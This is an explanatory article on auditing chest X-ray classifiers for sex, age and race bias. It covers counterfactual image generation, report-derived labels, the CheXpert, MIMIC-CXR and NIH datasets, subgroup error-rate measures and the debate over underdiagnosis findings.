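# Auditing chest X-ray classifiers for bias with counterfactual images

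## What a counterfactual audit of a chest X-ray model asks

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that takes a chest X-ray and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each finding on a fixed list. For example, it might return 0.62 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on a man's X-ray. If the hospital treats 0.5 and above as positive, the classifier reports an effusion. Would it have reported one if the same patient had been a woman?

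A counterfactual audit tests whether a classifier's output for a patient would change if that patient had a different sex, age or self-reported race. The auditor models how these characteristics shape the X-ray, generates the image each patient in a test set would have had with different characteristics, runs the classifier on it and compares the output with that for the original image. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) did this for pleural effusion, with 16 generated images per patient covering two sexes and eight ages between 20 and 90. Age, sex and self-reported race are protected attributes, meaning patient characteristics on which a diagnosis should not improperly depend. Some dependence can be proper because disease itself varies with some of these attributes, above all age.

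### How the classifier learns

A chest X-ray classifier is usually a neural network, a chain of simple numerical operations whose weights are learned from examples. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, compared several designs and chose DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network that many later studies also use. The earlier layers turn the pixels into numerical features. For each finding, the final layer computes a weighted sum of these features and converts it into a number between 0 and 1. Some recent studies train only the final weights and leave the rest of a ready-made network unchanged, as Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) do in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*.

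Each training image carries a label y for each finding, 1 for present and 0 for absent. If the network's output is p, the training procedure computes the penalty

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

and adjusts the weights to lower it. An output of 0.9 costs 0.11 when the label is 1 and 2.30 when the label is 0. Any feature that helps to predict the label lowers the penalty, whether it shows the fluid or merely goes along with the fluid in the training images. A feature of the latter sort is a shortcut: it predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. Ibrahim and colleagues produced one on purpose. They removed between 80 and 95 percent of the men with effusion and of the women without it from the training data, so that female anatomy became a good predictor of effusion.

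For these datasets, a program extracts the labels for hundreds of thousands of images from the reports that radiologists wrote during routine care. Irvin and colleagues' program first locates every mention of a finding in the report's summary. It then uses grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive ("moderate bilateral effusions"), negative ("no pleural effusion"), or uncertain ("cannot exclude pneumothorax"). Finally, it combines the mentions of each finding into one label, which is positive if any mention is positive and blank if the report does not mention the finding.

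The program reads reports well. Measured against two radiologists who read the same 1,000 reports, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at best 1) was 0.996 for detecting a mention of effusion and 0.971 for detecting a statement that there is none, but only 0.707 for detecting uncertainty. The extracted labels agree less well with the images. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) compared several versions of these labels with the judgement of radiologists who saw only the images, and the F1 score, averaged over 14 labels, was between 0.34 and 0.44. That average comes from 154 studies and includes rare findings, so the score for effusion may well be higher. Part of the discrepancy probably arises because the radiologist writing the report has information beyond the image. According to the MIMIC documentation, radiologists at the Boston hospital where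 that dataset was collected see a clinician's summary of the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and earlier images. The documentation's sample report is for a woman sent for an X-ray because a clinician suspected an effusion.

Reports that don't mention a finding are another source of error. Many studies, including *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020), count an unmentioned finding as absent. In Chambon and colleagues' figures, 16 percent of images have an explicit negative label for effusion and 40 percent have no mention of it. If unmentioned cases count as negative and uncertain cases are left out, about seven in ten negatives come from reports that don't mention effusion.

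### The three public datasets

Three collections supply most of the images in this field.

| | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | NIH ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | Beth Israel Deaconess emergency department, Boston, 2011–2016 | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda |
| Images | 224,316 | 377,110 | 112,120 (frontal only) |
| Patients | 65,240 | 64,588 | 30,805 |
| Sex and age | yes | yes, through linked hospital records | yes |
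| Race and insurance | yes, since a later release | yes, through linked hospital records | no |

CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR share a list of 14 labels, one of which is "no finding". Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, ran the CheXpert labeling program and a second labeling program on the MIMIC-CXR reports and marked the cases where the two disagreed. The NIH list differs in part. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, extracted its labels with their own language tools. On an outside set of annotated reports, these tools found 82 percent of the effusions, and 93 percent of the cases they marked as effusion were correct.

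The demographic fields in a dataset limit which audits are possible. In 2020, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues could compare race groups only in MIMIC-CXR. Chambon and colleagues later released race, ethnicity, insurance, body mass index and other fields for CheXpert. The only demographic fields in the file list of the NIH Clinical Center's *NIH Chest X-ray Dataset of 14 Common Thorax Disease Categories* are age and gender, so nobody can audit a model for race on that dataset. Where race is recorded, it is an administrative entry. MIMIC's Boston hospital records it anew at each admission, and it may change from stay to stay, according to the MIMIC documentation. Lotfinia and colleagues use each patient's most frequent entry. MIMIC's age data have a smaller defect, since the *patients table* replaces every age above 89 with 91.

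The datasets also draw on different patients. The NIH hospital treats volunteers in clinical trials, many with advanced lung disease, whereas MIMIC-CXR comes from an emergency department. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) reports that Black patients make up 16 percent of patients in MIMIC-CXR and 5 percent in CheXpert. In CheXpert, 20 percent of images from patients aged 18 to 40 have no finding, compared with under 4 percent of images from patients over 80.

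### Measuring performance

Developers choose the decision threshold, the number that separates positive from negative outputs. For example, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues use the threshold that gives the highest F1 score for each finding on a separate set of images. Once the threshold is fixed, every patient falls into one of four cells. The following counts are invented for 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with 200 in each group having an effusion.

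| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, output positive | 160 | 180 |
| Effusion, output negative | 40 | 20 |
| No effusion, output positive | 80 | 160 |
| No effusion, output negative | 720 | 640 |
| Sensitivity | 160/200 = 80% | 180/200 = 90% |
| False positive rate | 80/800 = 10% | 160/800 = 20% |

Sensitivity, also called the true positive rate, is the share of patients with the finding whom the model marks as positive. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the finding whom it marks as positive. In the table, the model misses fewer women with the finding and incorrectly marks more women without it as positive.

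Both rates depend on the threshold, but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding gets a higher output than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For pleural effusion, Irvin and colleagues reached 0.97 against the consensus of radiologists on 500 studies. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who tested against report labels, obtained 0.93 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.89 on CheXpert.

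Two groups can have equal AUCs but unequal error rates. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width, the counts above correspond to an AUC of about 0.93 for both men and women, with the women's scores higher overall. Lotfinia and colleagues, who found this pattern between race groups in many chest X-ray models, point out that changing the threshold can address it without retraining.

A model is well calibrated if its outputs are accurate as probabilities, so that about 70 percent of the patients with outputs near 0.7 have the finding, for example. The expected calibration error measures how far a model departs from this. To calculate it, one sorts the patients into bins by output, takes the absolute difference in each bin between the average output and the share of patients with the finding, and averages these differences, weighted by bin size. Halving every output of a good model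 would make it poorly calibrated but would not change its AUC.

### A gap between groups is not the same as reliance

A subgroup gap is a difference in a model's measured performance between groups of patients. To calculate the sensitivity gap between sexes, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues subtract the men's rate from the women's, which gives 10 percentage points in the table. With more than two groups, they subtract the median of the groups' rates from each group's rate. Reliance means that the model's output depends on image features that carry information about a protected attribute. Either can occur without the other, though people often take one as proof of the other.

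A model's performance can differ between women and men even if the model does not rely on sex. If women at a hospital come for an X-ray earlier in their illness, with smaller effusions, a model that responds only to visible fluid will miss more of them, and its sensitivity for women will be lower. Changing a patient's sex in the image while leaving the fluid as it is would not change the output. Groups in the public data do differ in composition. In the MIMIC-CXR sample used in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023), 27 percent of White patients' images and 16 percent of Black patients' images have an effusion label, and the Black patients are two to five years younger on average. Balancing the test data for such differences removed part of the measured gaps.

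Ibrahim and colleagues built a classifier that relies on sex in a way that a comparison of AUCs cannot detect. They took an ordinary effusion classifier and, for every female patient, added a constant to the logit of its output, log(p/(1 − p)). With a constant of 1, an output of 0.40 becomes 0.64 for a woman and remains 0.40 for a man. Because the constant is the same for all women, their ranking relative to one another does not change, and neither does the AUC within either sex. The average penalty on the real CheXpert test images barely changed, from 0.444 to 0.443. This model takes sex from the patient's record, but it behaves like one that infers sex from the image and adjusts its output.

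Adding a constant to women's scores normally creates a difference in error rates at a shared threshold, like the one in the table, but it can also remove one. Suppose women's images would otherwise score one logit unit lower, say because overlying tissue makes the fluid fainter. The added constant then offsets that gap. Sensitivity, false positive rate, AUC and calibration can all be equal for men and women even though the output still depends on sex.

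A classifier can also contain information without relying on it. Neural networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, and the features inside a disease classifier may contain this information. But Glocker and colleagues stress that the final layer may give it no weight in the diagnosis.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

To tell whether a classifier relies on an attribute, an auditor needs to know what its output would be if the attribute were different. Comparing groups in the recorded data does not settle that. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in distinguishing three levels of question.

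Associations describe patients as they are, such as how often the classifier reports an effusion among those recorded as Black compared with those recorded as White. In the MIMIC-CXR sample of Glocker and colleagues, women account for 60 percent of Black patients' scans and 43 percent of White patients', so this comparison by race is partly a comparison by sex. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. For example, do(sex = female) sets sex to female for the whole population, and an audit can estimate how often the classifier would then report an effusion. A counterfactual starts from one observed patient's X-ray, such as a man's, and describes how it would have looked had he been a woman.

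A structural causal model gives answers at all three levels. It is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes, called its parents, and a noise term. The noise is exogenous, which means that it stands for everything that shapes the variable and is not among its modelled causes. The smallest useful example has two variables, sex S (1 for male, 0 for female) and the height X of the lungs on the film in centimetres, with made-up numbers:

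S := u_S

X := 22 + 3S + u_X

Here S is the only parent of X. The term u_X covers all other causes of differences in lung height between people, averages zero, and is independent of S. Under do(S = 0), the average height is 22. The average among recorded women is also 22, because nothing in this model influences both sex and lung height.

Computing the counterfactual takes three steps. For a man whose lungs are 27 cm high, abduction infers his noise term from 27 = 22 + 3 + u_X, which gives u_X = 2. Action changes his sex to female by setting S to 0. Prediction recomputes the height with the same noise, 22 + 0 + 2 = 24. As a woman, he would have had lungs 24 cm high, still 2 cm above the average for women.

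The answer depends on the equation as well as the data. If u_X is symmetric around zero, we could replace the second equation with X := 22 + 3S + (2S − 1)u_X, which reverses the sign of the noise for women. The distributions of lung height for men and women would stay the same, both with and without an intervention, but the same man's counterfactual height would now be 20 cm. We can't tell which model is right from any number of X-rays, because nobody can observe one patient as both a man and a woman.

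In an audit, X is the whole image, its equation is a neural network, and its parents are typically sex, race, age and disease, as in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025). The noise represents everything else that makes the patient's image individual. For the man at the beginning, the auditor infers the noise from his X-ray, sets sex to female, keeps the effusion and generates the counterfactual image. If the classifier returns 0.47 on it, the diagnosis has changed. This may be because the classifier relies on sex, or because the generator made the fluid fainter when it altered the anatomy. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore advise auditors to validate the generator and to keep conventional tests on outside data.

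An audit begins by measuring the gaps between groups and running whatever tests are possible with real images. The auditor then draws the causal graph, builds the image generator and checks the images it produces. Only then does the auditor run the classifier on those images, compute how much its outputs change, and judge whether the change is unfair.

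## Measuring the performance gaps between patient groups

An audit starts by measuring the classifier's performance in each group of patients. This requires test images, their labels and a record of each patient's age, sex and race, but no causal model. Researchers have reported subgroup gaps in all three of the large public collections. They agree less on which groups the classifiers perform worse for, and they have disputed what a gap means when some groups are ill more often than others.

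### Sex balance in the training data

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, studied what happens when one sex is scarce in the training data. They trained one DenseNet-121 on men's X-rays from the NIH collection and another on women's, then tested both on each sex. The male and female sets had the same number of cases of each disease, so neither network had more examples to learn from. Across 20 random splits of the data, AUC was consistently lower when a network was tested on the sex it had not been trained on. The same tendency appeared with two other network designs and with the CheXpert images.

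They also trained classifiers on mixtures of images from male and female patients. When one sex supplied only a quarter of the images, average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with an even split. Raising a sex's share from half to all of the images did not significantly improve its average AUC, so balancing the data did not measurably harm performance for the better-represented sex.

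Balancing the training data does not close every gap, however. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the experiment with one image per patient, because some NIH patients have a single image and others as many as 184. For pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), men in the NIH data had the higher AUC even when the training set contained only women, whereas in CheXpert women had the higher AUC.

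One suspected cause was breast tissue, which can leave the lungs underexposed. Weng and colleagues cropped off the lower two fifths of every image, and the gap remained. They also tested each pneumothorax classifier on the other collection's images. Large gaps appeared only on NIH test images, whichever collection the classifier was trained on, so much of the gap must come from the NIH test data, perhaps from label errors, the mix of patients or image quality. An auditor can't assume that a gap found at one hospital exists at another.

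### The 2021 study of underdiagnosis

In 2020, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had compared sensitivity between groups and found gaps that did not significantly track each group's share of the disease. The following year, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, turned to the label "no finding". For this label a false positive is an ill patient whom the model declares healthy. They called the share of such patients the underdiagnosis rate:

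underdiagnosis rate in group g = P(model outputs "no finding" | patient has a finding, group g)

This equals the false negative rate (1 minus sensitivity) of a model that detects disease of any kind. They chose it with triage in mind, because a hospital that uses a model to sort the queue would give low priority to a sick patient labeled healthy, whereas a patient given the wrong disease label would at least see a clinician.

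Researchers trained DenseNet-121 models on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection and all three combined, 707,626 images in total, and applied the same threshold to all patients. In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. Medicaid is the American public insurance for people on low incomes, and the researchers used it as a rough indicator of poverty. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The smallest of these combined groups did not always have the highest rates.

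The pattern for age and sex was the same in CheXpert and the combined data, but in the NIH data men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. The NIH test set has only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80, and its "no finding" label rules out a different list of diseases. Either could explain the exception, as could selective admissions at the NIH's research hospital.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues considered whether the model was merely noisier for some groups, which would produce more errors in both directions. Instead, in groups where the model declared more ill patients healthy, it declared fewer healthy patients ill, which the researchers interpreted as selective underdiagnosis. The ranking of groups changed when they measured the share of patients declared healthy who were actually ill. This share was lower for women than for men, and lower for younger than for older patients.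 They attributed this to differences in how common disease is in each group.

### The dispute over prevalence, labels and confounding

*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) objected that we should expect such gaps when a classifier uses one threshold for groups with different rates of disease. In CheXpert, 7 to 9 percent of women over 40 have no finding, depending on race, compared with 14 to 21 percent of women under 40.

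In an invented example, a model gives each patient a score of 0.1, 0.4 or 0.8 for the presence of any disease. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, so 10, 40 and 80 percent of the patients with these scores are ill. The hospital classifies patients with scores of 0.5 or above as ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scoring 0.1 (of whom ill) | 400 (40) | 700 (70) |
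| Patients scoring 0.4 (of whom ill) | 200 (80) | 200 (80) |
| Patients scoring 0.8 (of whom ill) | 400 (320) | 100 (80) |
| Prevalence | 440/1,000 = 44% | 230/1,000 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 120/440 = 27% | 150/230 = 65% |
| False positive rate | 80/560 = 14% | 20/770 = 3% |

The model misses 27 percent of the ill patients in group A and 65 percent in group B, although a given score means the same risk in both. Most of the ill patients in group A score 0.8, whereas most of those in group B are among its many low-scoring patients. Group B also has fewer false alarms, so the two kinds of error move in opposite directions, as they did in the 2021 study. Of the patients classified as healthy, 20 percent are ill in group A (120 of 600) but only 17 percent in group B (150 of 900). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same reversal when they changed the measure. A score that means the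 same risk in every group can produce their whole pattern.

One threshold can give two groups equal error rates even when disease is more common in one of them. This would happen if ill patients had the same distribution of scores in both groups, and healthy patients did too. But a score of 0.4 would then mean a higher risk in the group with more disease, so the score would be miscalibrated in at least one group. When prevalence differs, an imperfect model generally can't be calibrated within each group and also have equal error rates.

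The MIMIC-CXR results in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* fit the example well. Two of the paper's authors had also worked on the 2021 study. At a fixed threshold, a "no finding" model labelled ill patients as healthy more often when they were Black than when they were White. It also correctly labelled healthy Black patients as healthy more often than healthy White patients. Neither AUC nor calibration error differed significantly between the two groups.

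Using a separate threshold for each group would narrow such a gap. With a threshold of 0.3 for group B, the model would miss 30 percent of the group's ill patients and raise false alarms for 18 percent of its healthy ones, close to the rates in group A. But patients with a score of 0.4 would then be classified as ill in group B and healthy in group A, even though their risk is the same. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued against separate thresholds in 2021 because thresholds for small groups are hard to estimate, the boundaries of race are unclear, and the hospital would need to know each patient's group. They also argued that equal underdiagnosis rates remain desirable when prevalence differs, because patients the model misses are disadvantaged whatever the reason.

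Bernhardt and colleagues wrote that the remedy for a performance gap depends on its cause, even though the harm may be the same. New thresholds or reweighted training data can correct for differences in prevalence, but if the labels are systematically wrong, someone has to relabel the images.

Wrong labels also make the measurement itself unreliable. Suppose doctors overlook disease more often in one group, so some of its ill patients are labelled "no finding". A model that has learned to make the same mistakes will match the test labels, and the comparison may show no gap, while a model that correctly recognises the disease will appear to raise false alarms. Bernhardt and colleagues pointed out that the 2021 study drew its training and test images at random from the same data, so any such bias would be in both.

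The "no finding" label is unreliable. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the labelling program had marked "no finding" and agreed with 64.1 percent of the labels. The labels' accuracy did not differ significantly between sexes or ethnic groups, but it was lowest for patients over 80. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* describes a test of four labelling tools against three radiologists that also found evidence of age bias. Labelling errors are therefore a more plausible cause of age gaps than of race or sex gaps. But the radiologist in the first test saw only the reports, so could not tell whether the original readers had missed disease more often in some groups.

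In *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised the problem of confounding, which arises when groups differ in some other respect that also affects the error rate. For example, age may explain part of the race gap, because younger patients had higher underdiagnosis rates and Black patients in MIMIC-CXR are younger on average than White patients.

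The original authors replied to both letters. According to Lee (2022), a news report on the exchange in *Diagnosis*, they accepted several points, including the effect of prevalence, the difficulty of training on biased data and the weakness of the automatic "no finding" label. They maintained that the datasets contain biases, which developers must address before hospitals use such models. The measured rates still describe how these models behave on these data at that threshold, but they are weak evidence that the models themselves treat equally ill patients differently.

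### Foundation models

A foundation model is a network trained on a large, varied collection of images, which developers then adapt to particular tasks with little extra data. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues examined one whose training data included more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Users could obtain the model's features but not alter its weights, so the researchers trained three small classifiers on the features and compared them with an ordinary DenseNet-121 trained on the same patients. They used 127,118 CheXpert radiographs from 42,884 patients, kept 38,240 of the radiographs for testing, and resampled this test set so that the patient groups had similar ages and rates of disease.

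Each model's threshold was set to give a false positive rate of 20 percent over all patients, and performance was measured by Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For "no finding", the J of the foundation-model classifiers was 6.8 to 7.8 percent lower for women than the average over all groups. For pleural effusion, it was 10.7 to 11.6 percent lower for Black patients. These gaps were larger than those of the DenseNet, which also performed better overall. Because the resampling had evened out age and prevalence, the main objections to the 2021 study do not explain these results, although label errors still could.

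In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined models that learn from X-rays paired with their written reports. Their main example, CheXzero, learned without disease labels, so in theory it had less opportunity to absorb the biases of whoever assigned them. They tested it on five X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. In MIMIC-CXR, it misclassified women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 as healthy more often, much as the 2021 study had found. The rate of this error differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

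Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with three radiologists who had independently read 666 CheXpert images. CheXzero ranked patients about as well as the radiologists or better, with an AUC of 0.938 for effusion. But its gaps in false negative rate by sex, age and race were larger than the radiologists' for effusion, lung opacity and an enlarged mediastinum. This suggests that the gaps do not simply reflect harder images in some groups, though the comparison rests on few patients. About 5 percent of CheXpert images are of Black patients, so if the test set is typical, it contains some 36 images of Black patients, only some of whom have any given finding.

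A further test covered 48 findings in PadChest, a Spanish chest X-ray dataset. Sensitivity differed by more than 5 percentage points between the sexes for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 for 45 findings. The largest sex gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, with a reported 95 percent confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0. Only 102 images showed that finding, so sampling error alone would give an interval several times as wide, and the number of large gaps is stronger evidence than the size of any one of them.

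A better classifier does not necessarily have smaller gaps. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) attached three kinds of classifier to Rad-DINO, another foundation model, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR after balancing the groups. The most elaborate one raised the AUC for effusion from 0.908 to 0.944 and performed best on all eight labels. Its race gap was smaller than the simplest classifier's for lung lesions but consistently larger for pneumonia. The gaps also did not grow with the amount of information about race in the features. Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure gaps separately for each task.

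### Recent results and where they conflict

The most careful recent study of a single finding is *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, by Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026). They trained a network to detect pneumonia and tested it on 1,000 images, 250 with pneumonia and 250 without for each sex, so prevalence was the same for both. They averaged the outputs of five training runs and used one threshold. AUC was 0.882 for men and 0.837 for women, a gap of 0.045 (95 percent interval 0.002 to 0.091). The network detected nearly as many pneumonias in women as in men (200 against 205), but it raised more false alarms for women (73 against 55). The interval for the false alarm gap was 0.6 to 14.5 percentage points.

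Women are disadvantaged here in the opposite way from the 2021 study, in which models too often classified them as healthy. The two studies differ in the finding examined, the labels and the prevalence, and any of these could explain the reversal.

Haupt and colleagues then retrained the network with sex-balanced sampling and a penalty on features that reveal sex. After this, false alarms stood at 69 for women and 63 for men. The gap narrowed mostly because false alarms rose among men. The gap in sensitivity grew from 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points in favour of men, although its interval still included zero.

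Other studies disagree even when they use the same dataset. *CLARiTy* (2025) reports a sex difference in AUC of only 0.001 to 0.003 on 25,595 NIH test images, averaged over all findings. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports better performance for men than for women in the NIH data, CheXpert and PadChest, with the clearest difference in CheXpert. An average over findings can hide gaps that favor men for some diseases and women for others, as Weng and colleagues observed in the NIH data. *CLARiTy* also states that its analysis lacks the statistical power to support conclusions about subgroups.

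Performance gaps tend to be larger between age groups than between men and women, but the age group with the worst performance varies between studies. In *CLARiTy*, patients under 40 have the lowest AUC, 0.749 for one version of the model, compared with 0.795 to 0.805 for the older groups. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* reports the best performance for patients aged 40 to 64 in all three datasets. For an enlarged heart in CheXpert, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports scores on one measure of 0.91 for patients up to age 60 and 0.84 for older patients, compared with 0.88 for men and 0.87 for women.

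Some of these conflicts arise because the results use different measures. In MIMIC-CXR, "no finding" models wrongly clear young patients most often, yet *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* found the lowest AUC in older patients. A model can be worse at separating ill from healthy patients in the older group but still miss more disease in the young, because both groups share a threshold set for a population in which most people are ill.

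The threshold can be the most important factor in how many rare findings a model misses. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) describes a model for VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, that missed 70.5 percent of rare findings in the worse-served sex and 82.2 percent in the worst-served age group. Training with more weight on rare cases in small groups, then choosing thresholds to suit rare findings, cut these rates to 15.7 and 13.3 percent, although the average ranking score rose only from 0.611 to 0.635. On MIMIC-CXR the improvement was much smaller, and the model still missed 74 percent of rare findings.

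General-purpose chatbots show gaps too. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* evaluates GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded, on CheXpert samples balanced by sex and disease. Most sex differences were modest, and they appeared mainly in false positives from particular models on particular findings.

Much less is known about the products that hospitals buy. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 validation studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Only 77 studies reported both the number of patients and the product's performance for any group defined by sex, age or race, and only 8 did so for race or ethnicity. Of the 79 studies of chest X-ray products, 24 reported performance by group. Neither newer studies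 nor studies without manufacturer funding were significantly more likely to do so.

An acceptable overall figure leaves room for a very poor one in a subgroup. If a product finds a share S of all cases, and a group makes up a share x of those cases, the lowest sensitivity the group can have is

1 − (1 − S)/x

or zero if this is negative. The bound describes the extreme in which every missed case belongs to that group. Walston and colleagues apply it to Lunit Insight CXR, the most studied product, with an average sensitivity of 84 percent. With women at 47 percent of patients, their sensitivity could be as low as 66 percent. For a group that makes up 14 percent, it could be zero. These are limits on what the published averages can exclude, and nothing indicates that the product comes near them.

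Nobody has been able to combine the published gaps into one estimate. Alluhaibi (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, reviewed 87 publications and found sensitivity gaps between 6.2 and 28.1 percentage points in peer-reviewed work on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Only five of the studies defined their gaps explicitly enough to compare, and their definitions did not match.

### How to measure a gap

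The auditor should choose the groups before looking at the results. These are usually sex, age band, recorded race and, where the data include it, insurance type. The auditor should also include intersections of these groups, because a model can perform acceptably for women and for Black patients overall but badly for Black women. However, two sexes, four age bands and three race groups already make 24 combinations, and some will contain very few patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left out groups with 15 members or fewer, as well as patients on Medicare, whose insurance status depends largely on their age.

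The auditor should also count the patients with missing entries. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues report that about 100,000 MIMIC-CXR images lack race and insurance data because the patients were not admitted from the emergency department. A race gap in that collection is therefore measured among patients who were ill enough to be admitted.

No single measure is enough. False negative and false positive rates, at the threshold the hospital will use, show which groups each kind of error affects most. AUC and a calibration curve for each group help to explain differences in these rates. If both are similar across groups, the cause is probably the threshold combined with a different mix of patients, as in the example of groups A and B. If AUC differs, a new threshold won't remove the problem. Youden's J can hide a gap because it adds the two kinds of error together. In the table of men and women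 in the first section, J is 0.7 for both sexes, although the model misses effusions at twice the rate in men and raises false alarms at twice the rate in women.

The threshold itself should come from a separate set of images. If the hospital will apply one threshold to everybody, the audit should too.

Auditors usually compute a confidence interval for a performance gap with the bootstrap. The auditor draws a new test set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, and computes the gap. After repeating this a thousand times or more, the auditor takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. The auditor should draw patients rather than individual images, because several images of one person are not independent. The interval should be for the gap, since the separate intervals of two groups can overlap even when the difference between them is statistically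 significant.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues based their confidence intervals on five training runs with the same division of patients. The intervals therefore capture the randomness of training, but not the uncertainty from which patients happened to be in the test set.

An audit of 14 findings in ten groups yields 140 comparisons, and about seven of them would appear significant at the 95 percent level even if no true gap existed. The auditor can name a few main comparisons in advance, correct for the number of tests, or confirm surprising gaps on new patients.

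**Number of cases.** The precision of a group's sensitivity depends on how many of its members have the disease, however many healthy patients the test set contains. To estimate a sensitivity S to within a margin h on either side, with 95 percent confidence, an auditor needs roughly

n = 1.96² × S(1 − S)/h²

patients with the disease. For a sensitivity of 90 percent and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 139, the number that Walston and colleagues obtained with a slightly more exact formula for tuberculosis. If one patient in ten has the disease, the test set needs about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined may be too small.

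A gap between two groups is harder to estimate precisely than a single group's rate because both rates are uncertain. With 139 cases in each group, the margin of error for the gap is about 7 percentage points, and reducing it to 2.5 takes about 1,100 cases per group. With 250 pneumonia cases per sex, Haupt and colleagues could only place the sensitivity gap between 4.9 points in favour of women and 9.0 in favour of men.

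Small intersectional groups rarely reach such numbers. A test set of 10,000 patients, of whom 5 percent are Black and 20 percent have an effusion, would probably include about 100 Black patients with an effusion, perhaps 50 of them women. If the model finds 45 of those 50, its sensitivity for Black women could be from 79 to 96 percent. The auditor should report that range and should not call the group safe just because the gap was not statistically significant.

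Even a precisely measured gap does not prove that a classifier relies on signs of a patient's group, because less accurate labels, milder disease or poorer images in one group could also produce it. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* adds that some gaps have clinical causes, such as many older patients having several illnesses at once, and that forcing equal performance can make the model worse for everybody. Haupt and colleagues' network raised 18 more false alarms for healthy women than for an equal number of healthy men. An auditor can't tell from those counts whether the network would have cleared the same women if their X-rays had shown male anatomy.

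## Testing on real images whether a model uses age, sex or race

A classifier can rely on a patient's race only if the X-ray contains information about it. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that it does, although radiologists generally believe that identifying race from such images is almost impossible. The researchers trained networks to predict whether a patient had self-reported as Asian, Black or White. They used MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta, which together covered about 209,000 patients. On new patients from the collection it was trained on, one network design reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for each group. On the other two collections, it reached 0.91 to 0.98.

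A disease classifier could therefore detect race without anyone intending it. Researchers have since used real X-rays to study what the networks recognise and whether their diagnoses depend on it.

### What the networks recognise

Gichoya and colleagues first tried to predict race from other patient data, without the image. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and disease labels gave 0.61 at most. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65. Networks trained on the X-rays could predict race even in patients with no finding (AUC 0.91 to 0.95). They could still predict it after the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density (0.96 for Black patients in MIMIC-CXR).

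The information about race was spread across the image. One ninth of the image was usually enough to reach almost the same AUC as the whole image. When the researchers filtered out all but the fine detail, the networks still recognised race in images that the team's radiologists could no longer identify as X-rays. Blurring reduced performance more, lowering the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72.

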